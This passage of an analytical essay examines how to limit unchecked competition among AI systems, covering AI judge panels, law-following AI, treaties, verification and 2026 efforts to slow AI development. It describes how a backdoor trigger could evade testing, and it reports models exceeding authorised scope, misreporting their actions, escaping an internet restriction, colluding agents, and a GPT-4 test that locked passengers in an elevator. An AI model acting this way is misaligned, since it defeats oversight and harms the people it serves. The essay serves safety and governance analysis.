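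The formula also implies that a panel of any size is worth at most 1/*ρ* independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation on the main set of questions was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and any number of similar models would be worth at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would hardly ever all be wrong on even one of them. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

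A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found less benefit from mixing developers, since leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as those from a single company. When they added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to being equivalent to 3.8. But on one of their two tests,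 the mixed panel was right slightly less often than three of the leading models voting alone.

These experiments are a strong reason not to treat agreement among AI judges as proof that the judges are right. A vote among fresh copies of one system would give even less protection against a flaw in the original, because they would all have exactly the same training. However, the experiments measure shared mistakes on difficult questions, some of which people also disagree about, rather than shared bad goals. They also don't refute Forethought's proposal, which uses voting only against random drift and relies on testing to find systematic faults.

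### Law-following AI

The rules could be a short list, like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, or the whole body of human law. Legal scholars used to imagine translating a few legal rules into computer code. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider this approach out of date because AI systems can now read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. They argue that AI agents, which they define as systems able to do computer work as well as human experts, should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for order it. O'Keefe had proposed the idea in a 2022 post, *Law-Following AI 1*, which defined a law-following AI as one designed to comply rigorously with a set of human rules.

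The opposite of a law-following agent is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its employer more harm than good. A government staffed by henchmen would have no soldiers or officials who might refuse an illegal order. Law-following agents would partly restore this check, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues most want them in government. They would rather agents follow the law than values chosen by AI companies, because elected legislatures make the law and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

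This is a more modest plan than building a world enforcer, since a machine can refuse an illegal order without having power over anyone. It could still help limit selection. If the law capped the copying of digital minds, law-following machines would refuse to exceed it. But someone would have to stop people from building machines without this restraint. *Law-Following AI* suggests chips that run only certified agents, which would leave much of the enforcement to whoever controls the chip factories and the certificates.

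### Rules that need interpretation

Most rules in ordinary language have clear cases and doubtful ones, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture". In his example, a rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. A cap on copying digital minds would be much harder to apply. A mind with half its memories removed might or might not count as a copy, and ten minds that shared most of their parts might count as ten or as one. Competitors would have a strong incentive to invent designs that fell just outside the rule.

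*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was given Asimov's laws and the role of a robot operating an elevator. A passenger told it that the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model decided to lock them in the elevator for their own safety. After being told that some time had passed, it released them on the grounds that keeping them there would now do more harm than good. Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction, could justify either decision.

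Courts limit this kind of discretion through precedent and appeal, which AI training mostly lacks. A study by He and colleagues tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules more clearly, and the other was to tell AI interpreters which method of interpretation to use. Both made the interpreters agree more often. Greater consistency would help people predict what an enforcer will do, but the experiments on voting show that consistent judges can make the same mistakes.

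*Law-Following AI* considers having each agent follow its best prediction of what a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, or an agent could decide an act was legal because it expected it could bribe the judge. Some rules that bind governments also rarely come before a court. And if all agents followed the courts, a single judge could change how every agent in the country behaves. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore suggest giving such cases to panels of three randomly chosen judges.

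If one judge in twenty were corrupt, a random panel would have a corrupt majority about 0.7 percent of the time. But a plotter who could bring a hundred similar cases would have about an even chance of getting at least one such panel. Random panels would therefore need either a higher court or a rule that no ruling changes the machines' behaviour until other panels have confirmed it.

### Hidden loyalties and unauthorised action

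The builders of an enforcer could give it a secret loyalty to themselves. Error correction and resets, which are meant to prevent drift, would then preserve that loyalty. The founders would have to find the loyalty before they gave the system any power.

They could test the system in simulated emergencies, but it might betray them only in response to a signal they could not produce. Forethought's example is the factors of a very large number. A computer can multiply two large primes in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A plotter could build the product into the system and keep the primes secret, and the system would behave perfectly until he entered them. Forethought suggests supervising the system more closely whenever it receives an unprecedented input, and using tools that let testers examine its internal computations.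 It thinks such tools would more likely than not become good enough if an institution were willing to spend heavily on them and choose designs that are easy to inspect.

AI systems can also exceed their instructions without any plot. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal tests. The model tended to go beyond what users had authorised, and it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become better at completing difficult tasks. An enforcer would have to overcome every obstacle that violators put in its way and still stop at the limits of its mandate.

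Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on a related model, GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway, for example because it believed the action was harmless. The tests took place in a simulation without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected that it was in one. In July 2026, however, more than a thousand OpenAI agents were involved in an incident that affected real systems, an unsanctioned action against Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The incident suggests that if AI systems supervise their own copies, the supervisors might join in misconduct instead of raising the alarm.

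None of this shows that a reliable enforcer is impossible. Companies built these systems quickly, for commercial work, and testing revealed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* mentions another OpenAI model that got around a restriction on internet access in September. A monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the training run took hours to stop. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it still controlled the model, whereas a world enforcer that went wrong in service might be able to resist anyone who tried to withdraw it.

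Forethought expects the builders of a lasting institution to have an easier task than today's companies. They would need only human-level AI, and they could spend years studying each design, because a dominant institution could forbid everyone else to use faster but less trustworthy systems. This advantage depends on somebody already being dominant, so until the AI enforcer was ready, people would have to hold the power it is supposed to keep from them.

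### Faithful enforcement of a bad rule

An AI system that enforced fixed rules perfectly would also enforce any mistakes the founders made in writing them. Human officials often soften a bad law. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house could be punished by death, and juries regularly valued the goods at 39 shillings to save the thief. A machine that valued the goods accurately would have condemned many more people to death.

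*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) notes that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Automatic compliance could also give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. The danger is worse in an autocracy, where law-following machines could report dissidents and prevent people from resisting. *Law-Following AI* accepts that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. But if an AI enforcer decided for itself when to disobey, it would no longer be enforcing fixed rules, and people would again have to trust its judgment.

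A limit on selection has an advantage here because it can work without perfect enforcement. For example, the authority could overlook a family that made one illegal copy of a dying relative and act only if the copies began to spread. Founders could write this leniency into the rules, which would make some mistakes less cruel. Leniency would not help if the rules protected the wrong things, such as a particular religion or the founders' own property.

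### Who may write and amend the rules

Even a small group of people finds it hard to write rules together. Anthropic, an AI company, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, and they submitted more than 1,100 statements. He et al. point out that some statements contradicted one another and that many would be too vague to serve as laws. A constitution for the world would have to satisfy people who disagree far more deeply, and the governments or companies that built the enforcer would have the most influence over the rules.

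The first version of the constitution would almost certainly contain mistakes, and some of its rules would become outdated. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that actions that are harmless when people take them can cause harm when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or scale, so laws may have to change as the technology does. The constitution therefore needs an amendment procedure, but anyone who gained control of that procedure would control an enforcer that nobody could resist.

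Founders have sometimes put particular rules beyond amendment. The German constitution of 1949 protects human dignity and democracy in this way. The United States Constitution used the same device for a much worse purpose, by barring until 1808 any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Even a clause meant to last forever holds only while officials and citizens respect it. As a last resort, a later generation can overthrow the whole constitution, but an AI enforcer could make that impossible.

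Forethought suggests that a good institution might resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The enforcer could protect the vote by preventing bribery, fraud and the mass production of voters, but it could not guarantee that voters would decide wisely. AI advisers might also influence the result without breaking any rule.

Whether a fixed constitution is safer than an amendable one depends partly on how long it has to last. If the first version has a 20 percent chance of containing a disastrous mistake, making it unchangeable at once means accepting that risk. If amendments could correct any such mistake in time but allowed a 0.1 percent chance of capture in each century, the amendable constitution would be safer for the first 223 centuries, after which the accumulated risk of capture would exceed 20 percent.

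One compromise would be to allow amendments for a limited time. If each century of experience halved the chance that a disastrous mistake remained, the best time to end amendments would be after about seven centuries, when the total risk would be a little under 1 percent. This calculation is too optimistic if most mistakes are discovered only when something new appears, such as a kind of mind the founders never imagined. Amendments might then have to remain possible for as long as anything new could happen, because ending them would make the remaining mistakes permanent.

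The majority needed to pass an amendment could also depend on what the amendment does. Reducing the enforcer's powers could let competition resume but would be unlikely to create a tyrant, while the main risk of extending them would be tyranny. People who feared tyranny more than competition would make the powers easy to reduce and very hard to extend. They would then have to accept that fast-growing competitors would campaign for every reduction.

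Until people trusted the enforcer enough to make it permanent, they would also need a way to switch it off. Whoever held the switch could use the threat of a shutdown to bargain for changes that the amendment procedure would not allow. Several powers could share the switch so that none could use it alone, but they would then have to keep watching one another.

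## Treaties and enforcement by several powers

If several powers have to watch one another anyway, they might enforce limits on selection themselves, with no machine or office above them. In this arrangement, called "polycentric enforcement", independent powers agree on shared limits, inspect one another and punish any member that breaks them. Anarchy also has no ruler, but the powers have not agreed on any limits, and each acts only against what threatens it. Under a central authority, one body enforces the limits and the rest obey.

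An alliance that did this perfectly would count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, but who can leave and who can veto matters more than the label. Each member keeps its own army and can leave, though the others may punish it for leaving. Nobody can order the alliance to act unless enough members agree.

Both of these protections against tyranny weaken enforcement. If ten powers join and each has a 1 percent chance of leaving in any decade, the chance that all ten are still members after a century is about 37 percent. The remaining members must therefore be able to contain any power that leaves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

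Vetoes make an alliance less reliable, just as requiring several bodies' consent would make a surveillance system less reliable. If any of five powers can block a penalty against a sixth, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to, at least one will block it 41 percent of the time. Requiring fewer votes would help, but it would also make it easier for a few powers to gang up on another.

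### Kant's league of states

Kant feared a universal monarchy and preferred a federation of free states. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he described a league that states would join to end war among themselves, but that could not force laws on them. He wrote that, in theory, states ought to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals do, and form a world republic. But states did not want that, so he settled for a league and accepted that hostility could always break out again.

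He placed much of his hope in republics, because citizens who would have to fight and pay for a war hesitate to start one. That reasoning is less helpful for limiting selection, because a limit on growth may also leave citizens worse off, and they might well vote against it.

A league also needs members who will accept the losses and risks of enforcement. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Although most members wanted Italy to stop, none wanted to risk a war with it.

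### Fishers who police themselves

In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), Garrett Hardin assumed that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a state manages it or divides it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people had shared a resource without either and had not ruined it. Assadi retells one from Alanya, Turkey, where fishers agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots.

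The fishers policed themselves, which took little effort. A man who found another boat in his spot knew at once that somebody was cheating, and anyone due to fish there later had a reason to take his side. The state still had some role, since the fishers left a copy of the list with the mayor and the local police.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight design principles in schemes for managing shared resources that lasted. The resource had clear boundaries, and it was clear who could use it. The rules suited local conditions, and users had a say in changing them. The monitors were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders, and people could settle disputes cheaply. Governments left the users free to organise, and large schemes were built up from smaller ones.

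Several of these principles are hard to apply to the whole world. Alanya could close its list of licences, but a new company, a new state or a colony in space could start competing without having agreed to anything. Violations may also be harder to spot than a boat in the wrong place, because a data centre full of unlicensed digital minds may look like any other data centre. Small first penalties make sense when a cheat gains one good day's fishing, but not when a first offence might give the cheat control over everyone else. The last principle is more promising, because if governments police their own companies and then inspect one another, each has to watch only a few others. Monitoring is also easier because only a handful of factories currently make the most advanced chips.

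### When keeping the limits is worthwhile

A simple repeated game shows how much quick detection matters. In each round, two powers either keep a limit or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5. Each power multiplies the next round's payoff by a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the following round's by *w*², and so on. Each promises to keep the limit until the other cheats, and then to cheat in every later round.

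Keeping the limit is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3 / (1 − *w*). Cheating is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, or 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Keeping the limit is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*,

which means that *w* must be at least 0.5. If cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes *w*^*k* ≥ 0.5. And if the cheat has a chance *p* of becoming so dominant that it gets 5 forever, *w* must be at least 1 / (2(1 − *p*)).

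| Situation | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|
| Cheating discovered after 1 round | 0.50 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.71 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.87 |
| After 10 rounds | 0.93 |
| After 1 round, with a 25% chance of permanent dominance | 0.67 |
| After 1 round, with a 40% chance of permanent dominance | 0.83 |
| After 1 round, with a 50% or greater chance of permanent dominance | No weight is enough |

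Patient governments can sustain a treaty even when cheating is detected slowly. The prospect of dominance is a worse problem, because if cheating is sure to win dominance, patience only makes cheating more attractive. A coalition therefore has to act while no member is close to a decisive lead.

The game overstates how well treaties work in one respect, because real inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly reported cheating in one round out of a hundred, the threat to cheat forever would end most agreements even though nobody had cheated. Real coalitions need milder penalties that they can lift, and these deter less. Even a weight close to 1 doesn't guarantee success, because a power that expects the other to cheat does best to cheat too.

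The payoffs may also change over time. Assadi cites Garfinkel's argument that prosperity should make conflict less attractive, because richer people value each extra dollar they could take from a neighbour less. But this depends on human psychology. An agent that only wants to grow will want more however much it has, and a treaty on selection most needs to restrain agents of this kind.

Some bargains also change the balance of power they are based on. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the first country might use its new resources to demand more, and if the second expects this, it may prefer to fight now.

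### Verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Its leaders did not admit to the programme until it was over.

A limit is easier to verify if it applies to something large and scarce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to cap the number of calculations that anyone may use to train an AI model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners did with them. The plan also bans research that would advance superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that better methods of building AI could weaken it.

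Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, and could leak sensitive information to inspectors. They also accept that it would create some ways for authoritarian rule to develop, though they think the present course creates more. A ban on research is the part most open to abuse, because inspectors would have to examine what people study as well as what they build.

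Leaks are a general obstacle to agreements, and they can prevent a military one altogether. Assadi points out that the United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing information that makes them easier to destroy. He mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests a digital inspector that has full access to a computer, reports only whether it found a violation, and then erases its memory of the inspection. Both sides could read its source code beforehand.

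### Deposits and treaty bots

Detecting a violation achieves little if the violator can refuse the penalty. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave.

According to Assadi, the political scientist Jon Hovi and his collaborators have argued that countries should instead pay large sums into escrow when they sign an agreement and lose them if they break it. Assadi thinks the idea could work for peace treaties too. In the game above, cheating gains 2 in the first round, so a deposit of more than 2 would deter even a power that cared nothing for the future. If inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, the deposit would have to exceed 20.

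Someone has to hold the deposits and be willing to keep them if a government breaks the treaty. Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The reserves were not a deposit, and Russia may not have expected to lose them, but the freeze did not make it withdraw. Deposits work better when the temptation to break a treaty is moderate. A government that expected to dominate the world by breaking it would accept losing any sum, and might expect to get the money back.

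"Treaty bots", machines that the parties build together to enforce an agreement between them, are a more ambitious remedy. Bostrom and Shulman think that for many purposes these bots would have to be at least as intelligent as people, since they would have to judge whether a breach has occurred. The parties could design a bot that both understand, but this fails if one can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it, provided the less skilled party can build a good enough bot.

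Flaws in verification software can be easy to hide. The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write malicious code that looked innocent to expert readers. For the 2015 contest, the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, on a scenario in which two states had agreed to dismantle warheads. A detector would compare each object with a trusted sample and give only a yes-or-no result, to keep the warhead's design secret. As Assadi recounts, the winning program altered how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material would pass as a warhead. A state could have used this to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

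A stricter programming language might have prevented that trick, but a treaty bot built like today's AI systems would be harder to check. The contest program was short, and the judges could read every line. The bot's "code" would be billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way, and a secret trigger might be impossible to find by testing. Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems will be able to prove their intentions to one another by sharing code, as some futurists expect, because such systems may be no more transparent to themselves than human brains are to people. For now, a bot that counts chips is more realistic than one that interprets a constitution.

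### The ozone layer and the bomb

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. It phased out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Eventually every country joined. Production of the controlled substances has fallen by about 99 percent.

The treaty also survived serious cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions were falling fast. The cheating went unnoticed for about six years, which might have ended an agreement between close rivals. But making cheap foam illegally could not turn anyone into a great power, and affordable substitutes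 had made compliance inexpensive.

Nuclear arms control has had more modest success in a much harder case. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, although much of that decline is due to the end of the Cold War. Most countries have never built a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps them with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help if they seek weapons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal to ban superintelligence, credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. It adds that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb without joining, and North Korea after leaving. It concludes that even one such failure with superintelligence would be intolerable.

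Arms reductions have worked partly because a little cheating hardly mattered. If two sides each declare 5,000 warheads and one hides another 50, its arsenal is 1 percent larger. If both declare none and one hides 50, it has a monopoly. So deep cuts are easier to verify adequately than complete abolition.

A treaty on selection could resemble either case. If violators take years to double in number, the other parties can detect them late and still correct the problem, as they did with CFC-11. If violators double in days, or if a short lead in AI is decisive, the treaty is closer to nuclear abolition, and no coalition has ever enforced anything that demanding.

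### A convention before the intelligence explosion

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill proposed one way to reach agreement in time. The United States would promise in advance to pause the most advanced AI development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI, so much that decades of change take place in months or years. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI itself, new weapons, the resources of space, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused and let others verify the pause.

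A panel of experts would use AI benchmarks, investment and economic data to decide when the threshold had been reached. The convention should meet late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI can help them deliberate. But it has to meet before one country is far ahead, while others can still threaten to withhold equipment or steal the technology. After that, cheating in the repeated game could win permanent dominance.

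Forethought considers the objection that the United States could ignore the treaties soon afterwards because it would have all the power. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word, and that the treaties could include guarantees, such as moving further AI development into an international project. The second reply is much better. He admits that the plan would not help if the change took only days or weeks, and that a leader only a few months ahead might not risk the pause. One commenter worried that the panel could declare an explosion that wasn't happening, or that everyone would wait for one while ordinary dangers built up.

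A month is very short. Governments took two and a half years to get from a general convention on ozone to the Montreal Protocol, which at first covered eight chemicals. The conference that founded the United Nations lasted two months and started from a draft the great powers had already prepared. MacAskill expects setting a date would likewise get people to do most of the drafting beforehand.

### Efforts to pace AI in late 2026

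In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed the obstacles to acting on it: domestic and foreign competition, profit and opposition from President Trump. At the end of the month, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By early December, Congress had passed no new laws and there was no real enforcement, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

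The companies' requests have become more specific. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wanted a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued.

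A six-week delay would set a leading company back, but the company could accept it without knowing what its rivals will do. It would need assurance about them before accepting a longer one. Evaluators inside each company would help expose cheating sooner, but they would not by themselves punish it. So far, the White House accord provides mostly for oversight that the companies arrange themselves. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January.

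Nobody could force the United States and China to keep a limit the way Congress could force American companies to. In September the two governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods of testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

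Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

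The two powers have begun to talk, but they have not agreed on any limit on developing AI, on inspections or on penalties. Such talks can still lead to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later. There may not be that much time to reach an agreement on AI.

### Whether the coalition could become a cartel

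David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because small companies, unlike big ones, cannot absorb the fixed costs of audits. Axios responded that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. Both points may be correct, because a rule can be necessary and still protect the companies that proposed it.

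The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids every other member to have nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate disarmament, but more than half a century later they all still have nuclear weapons. A coalition to limit AI could end up with a similar privilege. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and proposes a project that would seek at least a short-term monopoly, so that the developer has time to slow down.

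Cartels often collapse because member companies secretly sell more than their share. They face the same temptation as players in the repeated game, except that they agree on a high price instead of a shared limit, so the tools that hold a treaty together would also hold a cartel together. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination could help corporations form cartels and resist regulation, and make despots harder to overthrow.

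Several powers can also maintain tyranny together. After Napoleon's defeat, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to act together against revolutions. Austrian troops restored the king's absolute power in Naples in 1821, and Russian troops helped Austria crush the Hungarians in 1849. Each monarch could leave the arrangement, but this didn't help his subjects, who could no longer hope for support from his neighbours. The arrangement broke down in the 1850s, when Austria refused to support Russia in the Crimean War. It might have lasted longer if the powers had been better able to hold one another to it.

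A coalition would be less dangerous if it limited only a few things, published its findings and let any country join on the same terms, as the Montreal Protocol does. It would also be less dangerous if its members had different forms of government and remained rivals in everything else, because they would then be unlikely to agree on whom to oppress. But such rivals would find it harder to agree on inspections, and each would have more to gain from cheating.

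## How defenders of pluralism answer the charge of unchecked selection

Pluralism is the view that power should stay divided among several independent actors with no ruler above them. Much of its appeal is that these actors would find it as hard to oppress the whole world together as to enforce a limit together. But pluralists still have to explain what would stop the fastest-growing actors from crowding out everyone else. Some answer that rivalry corrects the mistakes it produces, some expect the weak to combine against the strong, and some think that a community with good enough defences does not need to win the competition.

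### Learning from rivals and leaving them

The law professor Ilya Somin, who wrote the Cato Institute essay against world government, favours free trade, open borders and rivalry between states. Governments that compete for investment and skilled workers have a reason to avoid ruinous taxes and rules. They can also copy one another's successes. Somin says the West's example helped to end communism in Eastern Europe, and thinks that new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged others in Latin America.

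He argues that leaving is in some ways a better kind of choice than voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters sensibly spend little time studying policy. A family that moves abroad gets what it chose, so it has good reason to learn about the place first. He expects ignorance to be worse in a world democracy, whose voters would have to understand the problems of every continent.

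Somin also imagines a world democracy with a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the risk over a century at 37 percent, but that is the chance that democracy survives, and the risk of dictatorship is about 63 percent. He thinks the yearly risk could be well above 1 percent where democratic habits are weak, and most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy.

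Separate countries fall to dictators too, but rarely all at once. If ten countries each have a bad government half the time, independently of one another, at least one has a good government 99.9 percent of the time. People then nearly always have an example to copy and a country to move to, provided that country lets them in. In practice, bad governments tend to arise at the same time, as they did in the 1930s, when many countries also turned away refugees from Germany.

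People's freedom to leave is a weaker check on selection, because the system they prefer may not be the one that grows fastest. Suppose a pleasant country grows at 2 percent a year and a harsh one of the same size at 3 percent, and people do all the work in both. If half a percent of the harsh country's workers move to the pleasant one each year, both grow at about 2.5 percent. If machines do nine-tenths of the work, the same migration moves the rates only to 2.05 and 2.95 percent.

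Exit can also undermine limits on selection, because the freedom to leave that protects people from bad rulers also lets agents that only want to grow escape good rules. Somin objects to a proposed 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies because it would suppress competition between governments. But that competition would also defeat a national tax on copying digital minds, since their owners could move to a country without one. Somin would rely on agreements among a few major powers for such problems, and these agreements have the usual difficulties of treaties.

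### Coalitions against a leader

Millidge calls a future ruled by one AI "monotheism" and a future with many AIs of roughly equal power "polytheism". He thinks the second is more likely. To win outright, an AI would have to double its abilities several times before its competitors caught up. If training each successor takes three to six months, as he says is now common, a developer with a six-month lead can train only one or two successors in that time. It would also have to turn its lead into control quickly. Hacking its competitors might be fast enough, but winning elections or buying up the market would probably take years.

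A leader might not need such a decisive moment if being larger also lets it grow faster. Millidge compares this to strategy games about building empires. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps pulling away, because land brings people, and people bring soldiers and more land. This happens much less against human opponents, because they anticipate it and combine against the leader.

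Suppose a leader has 30 percent of the world's power and seven rivals have 10 percent each. The leader can beat any two of them, but not four together. If its power doubles every year and theirs every two years, it will outweigh all seven combined in about two and a half years. If its power doubles every month and theirs every two months, the rivals have about ten weeks to form an alliance.

Coalitions against a dominant power have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. European states formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815, and eventually defeated Napoleon. In ancient China, alliances against the state of Qin repeatedly fell apart, partly because Qin bribed ministers and made separate deals. By 221 BC, Qin had conquered all six of its main rivals. Millidge accepts that coalitions form more easily in games, where players can talk instantly and care about little except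 winning. AI systems might be more like those players than like the ancient Chinese states.

He sees other advantages in having many AIs. If the first one has flaws, people can learn from it and build better ones, whereas a flawed singleton would allow no second attempt. A few dangerous AIs might do no more harm than criminals do in a safe country, as long as defence is at least as strong as attack and most other AIs behave well.

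But Millidge concedes much of the charge about selection. Even if every AI began with good aims, those that spent some of their effort helping people would expand more slowly than those that spent all of it on expansion. Their aims could also drift as they learned from one another, and he expects almost any random change to be bad for people. He also points out that precautions against a takeover by a dangerous AI would stop a well-meaning AI from removing dangerous competitors.

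Coalitions protect much better against tyranny than against value erosion. They form against whoever is becoming too strong, and have no particular reason to restrain a member whose harsh practices only keep it as strong as the others. In Millidge's games, the players usually end up in two evenly matched alliances that fight each other for the rest of the game. This balance of power is stable, but the fighting leaves very few resources for things like music or parenting.

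### Whether competition keeps anything worth having

Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk he published a few days later, is more hopeful. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. Suppose a species grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest when it is rare, and loses 0.05 points of that advantage for each percent of the population it makes up. It stops gaining share once it reaches 40 percent.

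This is a good argument against a future in which everything is the same, but it doesn't show that values would survive, since plankton have none. Millidge also argues that many human values came from competition. Groups that cooperate beat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, and anger, which makes people punish cheats. Play and curiosity helped our ancestors learn. He thinks competing AIs might develop something similar if they have roughly equal power, gain from trade, remember one another's conduct and cannot calculate every consequence in advance.

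He is unsure that AIs would meet these conditions. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because working out exactly when theft would benefit them is too hard. A clever enough AI might work this out each time. It might still almost always cooperate, but not because it valued honesty.

Cooperation also need not extend to the weak. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep trading favours, but doubts that concern for animals or other powerless beings would last. Bostrom's economy without conscious beings could still be full of modules that cooperate. So competition may well preserve the habits that make agents useful to one another without guaranteeing that any of them enjoys anything.

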